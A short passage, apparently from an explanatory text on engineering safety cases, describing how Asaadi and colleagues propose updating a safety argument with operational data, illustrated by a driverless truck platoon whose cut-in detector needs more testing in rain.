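The remaining reply is to update the safety case with data from operation. Asaadi and colleagues propose recalculating the numbers during a mission and revising the written argument between missions, when people have time to read it. In the rain example, suppose the first winter's logs show two cut-ins an hour instead of one. The detector must then miss no more than one vehicle in 2,000, and the 3,000 test cut-ins no longer support the claim. The haulier would have to keep the driverless followers off the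 road in rain until engineers had recorded another 3,000 cut-ins without a miss.
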